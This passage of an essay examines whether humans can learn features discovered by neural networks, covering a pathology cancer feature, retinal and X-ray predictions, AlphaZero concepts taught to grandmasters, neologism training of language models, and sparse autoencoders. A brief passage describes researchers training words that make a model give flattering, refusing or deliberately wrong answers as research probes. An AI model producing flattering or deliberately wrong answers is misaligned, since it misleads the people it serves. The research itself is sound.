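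The clusters come from another network, trained on everyday photographs and not on tumours, so they are not parts of the survival network either. They describe the tissue's appearance, which correlates with the scores. This is a sensible way to search without a list of concepts, but the other network could miss a feature that the survival network uses.

### Tumour cells next to fat

The researchers called all 200 clusters human-interpretable, but pathologists described only ten. For each cluster, they looked at 15 typical patches, each from a different patient, without knowing how the survival network had scored them. They filled in a form about the tumour, fat, scar-like tissue and immune cells, and added a description in their own words. Most descriptions combine familiar terms, such as "low-grade tumour" and "tubule formation". Some of the patches in one cluster were out of focus.

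The cluster that most strongly raised the risk score contained small clumps of moderately or highly abnormal tumour cells next to a lot of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour-adipose feature ("adipose" means fatty). The survival network gave patches in this cluster an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Among the known features that pathologists had marked on slides, the highest average was 1.03, for tumour cells that had entered blood or lymph vessels.

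Because the network averages over a patient's patches, patches with such high scores must raise the patient's score. This is good evidence that this kind of tissue affects the network's output, but it does not show which property of the tissue is responsible. The network could be responding to the fat, the small clumps, the two together, or something else the patches share.

The share of the tumour in this cluster also predicted survival nearly as well as the network did, with an AUC of 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. With AUCs in place of accuracies, the completeness formula gives this single cluster scores of 0.81 and 0.98. Yet ten clusters, including this one, leave about 40% of the variance in the network's scores unexplained.

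Wulczyn and colleagues next checked whether people could learn the feature. Two pathologists and three of the researchers studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and then sorted 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster. The pathologists' answers matched the clustering program's on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the researchers' answers matched on 90.0% to 95.5%.

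The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the 200 patches, more than either agreed with the program. One disagreed with the program on 26 patches and the other on 19, but they disagreed with each other on only 13, so on 16 patches they both disagreed with the program in the same way. If their disagreements with the program had been unrelated, we would expect only two or three such patches. The pathologists had evidently learned something in common that was not quite the program's cluster. Most likely they were looking for tumour cells next to fat, as the cluster's name suggests, while the program also included some patches that merely looked similar overall.

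### Whether pathologists could use it on patients

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature in a task closer to a pathologist's ordinary work than sorting small squares. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years of experience of the digestive system studied the example patches and discussed practice cases. They then examined all the tumour slides of 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy, under a microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated the feature in each patient as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

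They gave the same rating to 72% of the patients, and agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%. Since they called only about a quarter of the tumours widespread, they would have agreed on more than 60% just by chance. Kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues note that older features with established guidelines often do no better. For tumour cells in vessels, earlier studies with the usual stain found kappas of 0.23 to 0.28.

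The ratings also predicted survival. After allowing for the stage of the cancer, the death rate at any given time was 1.87 times as high in patients with the widespread feature as in those without it (hazard ratio 1.87, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). For deaths from the cancer itself, the hazard ratio was 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70).

The planned main analysis, which counted the feature as present if it was widespread or in several places, gave a weaker result, with a ratio of 1.55 for all deaths. For deaths from the cancer, of which there were only 36, the ratio was 1.86, but the interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62, so the data are compatible with no effect. Patients with the feature in one place or several places died at about the same rate as those without it, so nearly all the predictive value came from the widespread cases.

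Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) presents the work as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The study supports this, though with two pathologists and one hospital. It is weaker evidence that such features explain the network's scores, because L'Imperio and colleagues compared the pathologists' ratings with patients' survival rather than with those scores.

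### Pathologists who had found almost the same thing

Pathologists at the University of Augsburg were describing a very similar feature from their own experience while the network was learning from slides in Graz. They called it SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas", and published it for colon cancer in 2021, the same year the network's version was published. A tumour has the feature if a tumour gland or at least five tumour cells directly touch fat cells somewhere along the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

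Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two features using patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published. All 25 patches nearest the centre of the cluster met the definition of SARIFA, as did 66.9% of all patches in the cluster. None of the 125 patches from outside the cluster met it. In the cluster patches that did not meet it, a strip of other tissue often separated the tumour from the fat. Some contained only mucus next to the fat, and in others inflamed cells or small knots of nerve tissue in the fat looked like cancer.

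The human definition may even be the better one. Among 138 tumours without direct contact, Reitsam and colleagues found 45 with tumour cells close to fat. Survival in these patients was not significantly worse than in the rest. There were too few patients to rule out a modest effect, but the result fits the idea that contact is what matters. Genes for handling fatty acids were also more active in tumours with either feature, so the link may have a biological basis.

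The feature was missing from the patients' records and the standard staging system, but people could describe it in existing words and were about to do so without the network's help. The case therefore supports only a mild version of the claim about present vocabulary, that specialists lack a handy name for something that matters. It is very good evidence that people can later name what a network finds, because two groups arrived at nearly the same feature by different routes.

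There is now more evidence for the Augsburg version than for the network's. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) pooled the published results in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*. Across seven groups totalling 5,932 patients, those with the feature died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it. All the studies used past cases, some of the pathologists who introduced the feature took part in the pooling, and there were too few studies to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

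Naming a feature that one network uses does not fully explain the next network. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined another network that predicts survival from slides. They tried to predict its scores for 349 patients from the tumour's contact with fat, its depth and the state of the lymph nodes. Contact with fat was by far the strongest predictor, but together the three explained only 29.6% of the variance. The highest-scoring tumours also tended to be high-grade and to show a lot of budding. Adding grade and budding would presumably raise the share explained, though nobody knows by how much.

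Another network may have found a similar feature. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports tissue features that predict the spread of colorectal cancer to the lymph nodes even after adjusting for known variables. One of them consisted mostly of fat and inflamed cells, with occasional tumour cells. Reitsam and colleagues reviewed 35 patches of this feature in their 2024 study and found direct contact between tumour and fat in only 11. "Tumour next to fat" would be a fair description of both networks' features, even though the features differ.

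### Whether a set of examples is a concept

The tumour-adipose feature meets the definition of a human concept, because two pathologists learned it from examples and discussion, applied it to new patients without a computer and mostly agreed. However, only the pathologists' idea of the feature meets the definition, and the 16 patches show that this idea differs slightly from the cluster. Wulczyn and colleagues warn that the clusters are based on visual similarity, not on concepts from pathology, and suggest that pathologists refine them.

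The other 199 clusters have not been tested this way. We could show someone 50 patches from any of them, but the examples don't amount to a concept until people can sort new patches and agree with one another. Some clusters might be easy to learn, while others might have no boundary that a person could see. Patients in the first test group averaged about 2,000 patches each, so nobody would sort them all into 200 clusters by hand. The 73% to 80% is what a computer can achieve with the clusters, and we don't know how much of that people could reproduce by eye.

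### Sex from photographs of the retina

Eye doctors routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported, in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, that a network could predict a patient's sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, tests suggest that eye doctors do no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex from the photographs.

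Some doubted the result at first, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, wrote that nobody had yet replicated it. Others soon did, with lower figures. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* notes that Korot's network was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from its own source and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs of a mixed group of patients at a clinic, and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans.

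The search for the cues began with heat maps, which colour the parts of a photograph that most affect the network's answer. The maps highlighted the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, in one network and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in another. Even if the maps had agreed on a region, they would not have shown which of its features the network used.

A second approach started from features that ophthalmologists already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula that combines the angles of blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. The formula distinguished the sexes in young adults with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas had more green and blue, a more oval disc and one artery that ran closer to the fovea. The AUC is far below Poplin's 0.97 but only slightly below Munk's 0.80. The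 studies used photographs of different people, so we can't tell from either comparison how much of a given network's performance the named measurements would explain.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, went furthest towards teaching people the difference between male and female retinas. They studied heat maps from their own network and wrote down 14 guesses about how the two differ. Nine held up in a new set of photographs, and five of those held up in another. In the male retinas, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use these differences. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than people without medical expertise.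 Afterwards, they did significantly better.

So experts could now see a difference they had been unable to see before, and it can be described using only ordinary words such as "longer" and "darker". The explanation is still partial. Doing better than chance is much easier than matching a network, and the five differences are average differences between men's and women's eyes, so the network may also rely on others. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

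### Race from chest X-rays

Radiologists do not expect to see a patient's race in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from other hospitals.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the pattern of diseases 0.61, so neither could explain the result. They also tested bone density, since dense bone looks bright in an X-ray. They capped the brightness of the images, which removes most of the density information, and the networks still scored around 0.95.

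Gichoya and colleagues also filtered out the fine detail of some images and the broad shapes of others, and the networks still predicted race after a good deal of either kind of filtering. After strong filtering of the broad shapes, the radiologists on the team could not even tell that an image was an X-ray, but a network could still predict race from it. The information the networks used was spread across coarse and fine detail and across different parts of the chest, and the team could not identify it.

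William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) shows that networks' predictions of race depend partly on how the X-rays were taken and processed. The predictions shifted when Lotter varied the range of brightness an image displays and how closely it frames the chest. In the two large public collections he studied, such technical factors also differed somewhat between racial groups, so a network could infer race partly from how hospitals had X-rayed people. This weakens what had looked like one of the best examples of a feature beyond human description.

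Radiographers have names for all of these settings and adjust them every day. This part of the signal went unexplained because people looked for it in the body. It would count as a spurious feature, and it shows that what a network uses can easily seem unknowable when nobody has checked the right thing yet. But Lotter does not claim that the settings explain everything, and nobody has identified the rest.

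### Protein features that match no database entry

Biologists keep large databases in which experts record what is known about each protein, such as which part binds to a metal or crosses a cell membrane. Researchers can therefore check a network's features against a long list of human concepts. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in missing amino acids, much as an ordinary language model fills in words.

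Simon and Zou (2025), in *InterPLM*, studied the protein language model ESM-2 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into separate features. In the first version of the paper, they extracted 10,240 features from each layer of a small ESM-2 model and compared them with annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. In the best layer, 2,548 features closely matched an annotation, together covering 143 biological concepts. No layer had more than 46 individual neurons with a clear match.

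That leaves about three quarters of the features without a close match. An unmatched feature may represent unknown biology, but it may also represent something biologists know well that the database does not record, or a narrower version of a recorded concept, or it may be an artifact of the tool. Simon and Zou found that some of the unmatched features responded to consistent patterns across proteins. They had a language model describe features from examples, then tested whether the descriptions predicted where the features would be active in other proteins. Many did, including descriptions of features with no match in the database.

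Sometimes the database was incomplete. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short stretch of protein sequence that occurs in a family of enzymes. The feature was also strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no Nudix box, and another database confirmed that the protein has one. But biologists already had the concept of a Nudix box, so they gained only a new instance of it.

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used similar features to predict properties of proteins, such as how much heat they withstand and where in the cell they end up. Some of the useful features corresponded to known causes, but for others the researchers could only offer hypotheses. An accurate description of where a feature is active can still leave open what the pattern does in the cell, which only experiments on proteins can settle.

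### The cases nobody hears about

These examples all became well known because a network did something surprising or the search for the feature went well. Wulczyn and colleagues followed up the cluster most strongly linked to the risk score, which was also visually distinctive, so their success is not a good reason to expect the same with the 150th cluster. Researchers who fail to identify a feature seldom write a paper about it, and journals are reluctant to publish one. The published record might look much the same if 20 groups had tried to name a feature and only one had succeeded.

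Delavari and colleagues are a welcome exception, since they reported all 14 guesses, including the nine that failed at some stage. But even their figure measures how often people's guesses about the retina were right, not what share of the network's features people could learn.

There is also an opposite bias, toward results nobody can explain. A finding that a network can identify race from X-rays attracts attention because its method is unexplained, while a finding that a network uses tumour grade attracts less. We therefore can't learn how much of a typical network's behaviour people could name by counting published cases on either side. To measure that, researchers would have to draw features at random from a network, give specialists a fixed amount of time to describe each one, and publish the failures along with the names.

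## Teaching experiments with chess players and language models

Pathologists learned from examples to recognise tumour cells next to fat, but those examples came from a second network, which sorted tissue by its appearance. A stricter test of the reply would take a feature from the network that makes the decisions, teach it to people and check whether they can use it on new cases. Chess suits this test because the best programs play far better than any human, people have written about chess ideas for centuries, and researchers can mark a player's answer to a puzzle.

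Hewitt and colleagues write that the general concept behind AlphaGo's move 37 is still not understood, so nobody could run this test on it yet. But Go players seem to have learned from programs like AlphaGo. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players had improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. This is encouraging, though a player can copy a program's moves without knowing why they are good.

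### Known chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the program plays the move that the search rates highest.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for concepts that chess players already have. They could read many of these concepts accurately from the network's activations, although training had not rewarded human-like play. This is some evidence that neural networks and humans arrive at similar concepts, at least in chess. But like any study that starts from a list of concepts, it could not reveal what else the network had learned.

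In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a different chess network for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. Their probes were about 80–85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers only have to choose a move, so once the network has taken a well-placed knight into account, it may not need to keep that fact in a form the probes can detect. A concept that is harder to detect by layer 15 may still have shaped the decision.

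### Finding concepts without a list

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of concepts. They went through the program's own games and kept the positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that the search had chosen with a worse line that it had considered. If a concept explains the choice, there should be more of it along the chosen line. They therefore looked for a direction $v$ in activation space that solves

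$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t\le T .$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ is the same for the worse line, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of $v$. Keeping this sum small tends to produce a sparse direction, one that involves few neurons. (A list of zeros satisfies the formula as written, so a working version has to require that the difference exceed some margin.)

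Suppose a layer has three neurons and the lines are two moves long. The chosen line produces the activations (2, 1, 5) and (3, 1, 4), and the worse line produces (1, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 4). The first neuron is higher along the chosen line at both steps, and the other two are never higher. If the difference has to be at least 1, the smallest solution is (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first neuron.

Schut and colleagues mostly studied a layer with 16,384 neurons, so a single pair of lines leaves a huge number of possible directions. They narrowed these down by adding worse lines that branch off later. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, and ignored pairs whose lines the search had rated about equally.

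The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of strategic themes, the directions satisfied the inequalities in 90–92% of new cases. Shifting the network's activations along these directions could also make it solve more puzzles on the same theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions. Because the themes were already known, the results support the method more than they support any particular new concept.

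### The filter for teachability

Many of the directions found this way represent known concepts or fit only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate direction could be taught to another network. They collected positions that satisfied the candidate's inequalities. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

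The 97.6% of candidates that were rejected include familiar concepts and useless directions, so that figure is not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are unteachable. Schut and colleagues do not say how many rejected candidates were of each kind. An important concept that was hard to learn would also have been rejected.

Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Compared with them, students trained on positions selected for a concept needed less training to handle that concept and also improved more on random positions. The selected positions were therefore partly better for teaching chess in general.

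### Whether the concepts are new to people

To find where new concepts might be, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The rank of the input positions was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730), so the difference arises inside the network.

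This is evidence that AlphaZero's games produce activity in its network that human games do not, but not that the program has 412 extra concepts. A direction may not correspond to any concept, and a single unusual position can add one. The rank also doesn't count new combinations of existing directions. If human games already produce the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a position that produces (1, 1, 0) adds nothing to the rank, even if the combination is what's original. Finally, the comparison covers only the games, so it can miss ideas that a grandmaster understands but rarely plays because they're too risky.

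The novelty filter applies the same comparison to each candidate $v$. It tries to build $v$ from $k$ directions $u_i^{h}$ taken from human games and then from $k$ directions $u_i^{a}$ taken from AlphaZero's, and subtracts the remaining errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2 .$$

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried. They rejected 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teachability test, which left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter is fairly lenient because the candidates came from AlphaZero's games, and we would expect such directions to fit those games a little better even if the underlying idea were familiar.

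### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have each held a world title. They chose such strong players because they thought only people at the frontier of chess knowledge were likely to learn the concepts.

Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved four new puzzles for each. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats, but each score is based on only 12 to 16.

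| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |
| All four | 25% (13 of 52) | 46% (24 of 52) |

(These are the preprint's percentages. The journal version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%.)

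All four improved. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues add that scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. They give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85. With a standard error of 0.3 or more, the gain is less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. It is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much less decisive.

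A more serious problem is that the study describes no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice with this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. That is a fair point, but one grandmaster scored 0 out of 12 and so had evidently not been looking for the right kind of move.

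The experiment with players lacked a control that the experiment with networks had. Half of the players could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, or positions that illustrate a different concept. If players improved only on the concept they had studied, we could be much more confident that they had learned it. According to *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), few studies have used the knowledge of superhuman chess programs to teach people.

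The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in their comments on the final puzzles they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another. Even so, after the teaching they failed to match AlphaZero's choice in more than half of the puzzles.

### Old ideas in new combinations

One of the puzzles shows what the players were learning. White could move a bishop directly to a good square, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

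Chess players have long known about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. Schut and colleagues note that the concepts they found often combine and apply known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of human play. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero advanced a pawn that was protecting its own king to gain space. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. So each plan can be explained in existing words, but the concept itself is harder to describe briefly.

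They argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to ideas we already have, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term. That may be right, but then a good description could never be evidence against a concept's novelty. A more informative experiment would give some players only a written description and others only the puzzles. If those with the description did just as well, existing vocabulary would be enough to convey that concept.

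The grandmasters never saw names or labels for the concepts, so the study tests teaching by example. They could discuss individual moves in normal chess language, and one called part of AlphaZero's plan "not natural" while explaining what it achieved. But different players studied different concepts, so we don't know whether two of them would have formed the same idea, as the two pathologists mostly did, or whether one could have taught it to another.

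The teaching failed for at least one concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but, after studying the program's lines, rejected its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept, which may take more examples to teach. The study shows at most that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts from a machine. It can't establish what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filters and the choice of players both favoured success.

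### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used names instead of examples, and worked mostly in the opposite direction. A language model splits text into words and parts of words, and represents each one with a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, Hewitt and colleagues gave it a new embedding and trained only those numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as before.

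The training examples consist of a prompt $x$ that contains the new word $w$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Training looks for the embedding $E_w$ that solves

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where the penalty $L$ is smaller the more the model favours the preferred response. The word comes to mean whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

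The first word, which concerned length, was trained on answers that obeyed length limits. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma, a small language model from Google, to "ensure" 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, it never produced an answer of the right length. Many more of its answers met the limits when they replaced "ensure" with the new word.

Another new word stood for diversity. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within 10 tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses became much more varied and its chance rose sharply.

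In both experiments, researchers taught a human concept to a model. People already had words for length and diversity, and the difficulty was getting the model to act on them. Neither result therefore shows whether people can learn a concept that only a model has.

A third experiment went the other way. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them. They trained a new word for "good" on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. In the published examples, the "good" answer is effusive and the "not good" one refuses to help, even though the word never appeared with "not" in training.

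The difference is small partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. It is also hard to interpret, because Gemma both wrote and scored the answers, and Hewitt and colleagues report no scores for the ordinary word "good". If "good" worked equally well, the new word would have captured nothing more. No one tested whether people who read these answers could predict how Gemma would score others.

### Asking the model what the word means

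In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words in the language model Gemma for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or deliberately wrong ones. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve questions about what the word meant. A stronger model, Gemini, turned the replies to these questions into one long description.

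Such a description could easily be invented, so Hewitt and colleagues devised a check called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or a synonym and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the replacement} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

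For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A synonym that brought the average down to 22 would close half of the gap.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
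| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, so a description in existing English can often replace a new word. This supports the reply that people can name features later. However, all seven concepts began as plain English instructions, such as one to flatter the user as much as possible. The researchers had hidden a known concept in a new word and then recovered a description of it. This is a sensible test because the right answer is known, but it doesn't show that the method would work for concepts that are hard to express in English.

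A description can also score well without being accurate. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors or other fatal flaws, but the long description called for a random word, a string of characters or unfinished sentences. It closed 127% of the gap because a judge rated the resulting answers even more wrong than the training examples. Anyone who learned the concept from that description would expect gibberish rather than a plausible answer with a mistake in it.

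The synonyms are worse, and many seem to reflect the word that training started from more than the meaning that training added. Hewitt and colleagues started the new word for frequent use of "like" from the embedding of "single", and the model's first synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". They started the word for short answers from the embedding of "accurate", and got "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

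The strangest result was that the ordinary word "lack" made models give shorter answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it wrongly explained the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap to a single sentence. "Lack" also shortened answers from a version of Gemini that had never seen the new word, reducing the median from 37 sentences to 4.

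Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the right effect on a model but that people see as unrelated. It shows that plug-in evaluation tests whether a name has the right effect on a model, whereas an explanation needs a name that informs people, and nobody who read "lack" would expect a short answer. Researchers could test this by giving people the description and asking them to pick out answers that the new word had produced.

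Hewitt and colleagues came closer to teaching a model a concept without an everyday name. They trained a new word for Gemma that stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. The researchers trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers containing many numbers. When they asked for all three properties at once, Gemma scored 0.48 on a combined measure of success with the new words and 0.39 with examples. So Gemma could learn the concept and combine it with others. The concept has an exact mathematical definition, but a person can't tell from the definition or the word what such an answer looks like.

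Other researchers have since used the method, mainly to control models. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words worked better than LoRA when both used the same data and settings. LoRA is a common way of adjusting a model by training a small set of extra weights. When they asked the model what the new words meant, its answers occasionally included other words it had made up.

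In the original method, a model can read a new word but cannot write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that the model uses to produce the word, and uses a wider range of questions than "Give me a … answer". This would be a step towards a vocabulary that the model can both read and write, but the paper uses the new word for a different purpose. The word stands for an unwanted trait, serves as the whole system prompt during further training, and is absent when the model is deployed.

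## Naming the internal features of language models

Hewitt and colleagues taught language models new words for properties that the researchers had mostly chosen themselves. To name a feature that a model has learned on its own, someone first has to find it. Researchers have searched for such features in language models on a much larger scale than in chess programs or image classifiers.

A language model works on words and parts of words, called tokens. It starts with a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and every layer reads these lists and adds to them. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each one is to come next. To explain a decision, we have to explain why one token scored higher than the rest.

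### Why single neurons are hard to name

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. We would learn almost nothing from a label that covered all four. The same year, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions predicted well how strongly their neurons would respond to a piece of text.

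The usual explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated things is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features. Korean text produces the activations (1, 0), citations produce (0, 1) and recipes produce (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to Korean text and recipes, and the second to citations and recipes, so neither has a sensible name. The three directions do have sensible names, and someone who knew them could usually tell which feature was present. A text that is partly Korean and partly citations could also produce (0.6, 0.8), but such texts are less common than recipes.

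### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions when nobody knows them in advance. It is a small extra network that turns a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\ w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

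Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the directions, the weights $w_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In the example, the recipe direction rebuilds (0.6, 0.8) perfectly with a strength of 1. The Korean and citation directions together also rebuild it perfectly, but their strengths add up to 1.4, so the recipe direction has the lower penalty.

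The penalty also makes the rebuilt activations slightly too weak, even when the autoencoder has found exactly the right feature. If one feature is present with a true strength of $a$, the loss is smallest at $a-\lambda/2$. Part of the reconstruction error can therefore come from the penalty rather than from a missing concept. Other versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and limiting how many features can be active at once. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) define the method this way in *Sparse CLIP*.

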